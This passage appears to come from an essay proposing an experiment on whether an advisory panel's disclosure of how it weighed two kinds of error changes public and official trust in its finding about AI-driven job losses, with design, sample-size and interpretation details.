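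Before reading, participants would say how bad it would be to miss a real loss of jobs and to announce a false one. Afterwards they would rate the panel, estimate the probability that AI had cut jobs, and decide whether they would state the finding themselves. Researchers could use the break-even loss ratio of 2/3 to count how many people made the choice that fitted their own values, which a trust rating can't show.

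A week later, half the participants in the first and last groups would read a news story revealing that the panel had voted on which error was worse. This would have been hidden from the first group, but the last group would already know most of it. If trust fell much further in the first group, Moore would be right that concealment makes trust fragile, and the size of the fall would be the figure missing from the comparison with the chance of exposure.

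To have an 80% chance of detecting a quarter-point change in trust, researchers would need about 425 people for each version, assuming ratings vary as much as in the replication. They could recruit that many members of the public online, but not government officials. Each official could instead read four briefs on different topics, one in each format, so 100 officials would supply 400 readings. The researchers should recruit officials from several countries, because the UN panel advises all of them and both studies of Spence used only Americans.

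Suppose people who read the declaration rated the panel lower but still accepted the 60% figure, and more of them made choices that fitted their own values. The panel would then have lost some goodwill without misleading anyone. If they also dismissed the figure, John's fear would be justified, at least for panels that declare their weightings that way.
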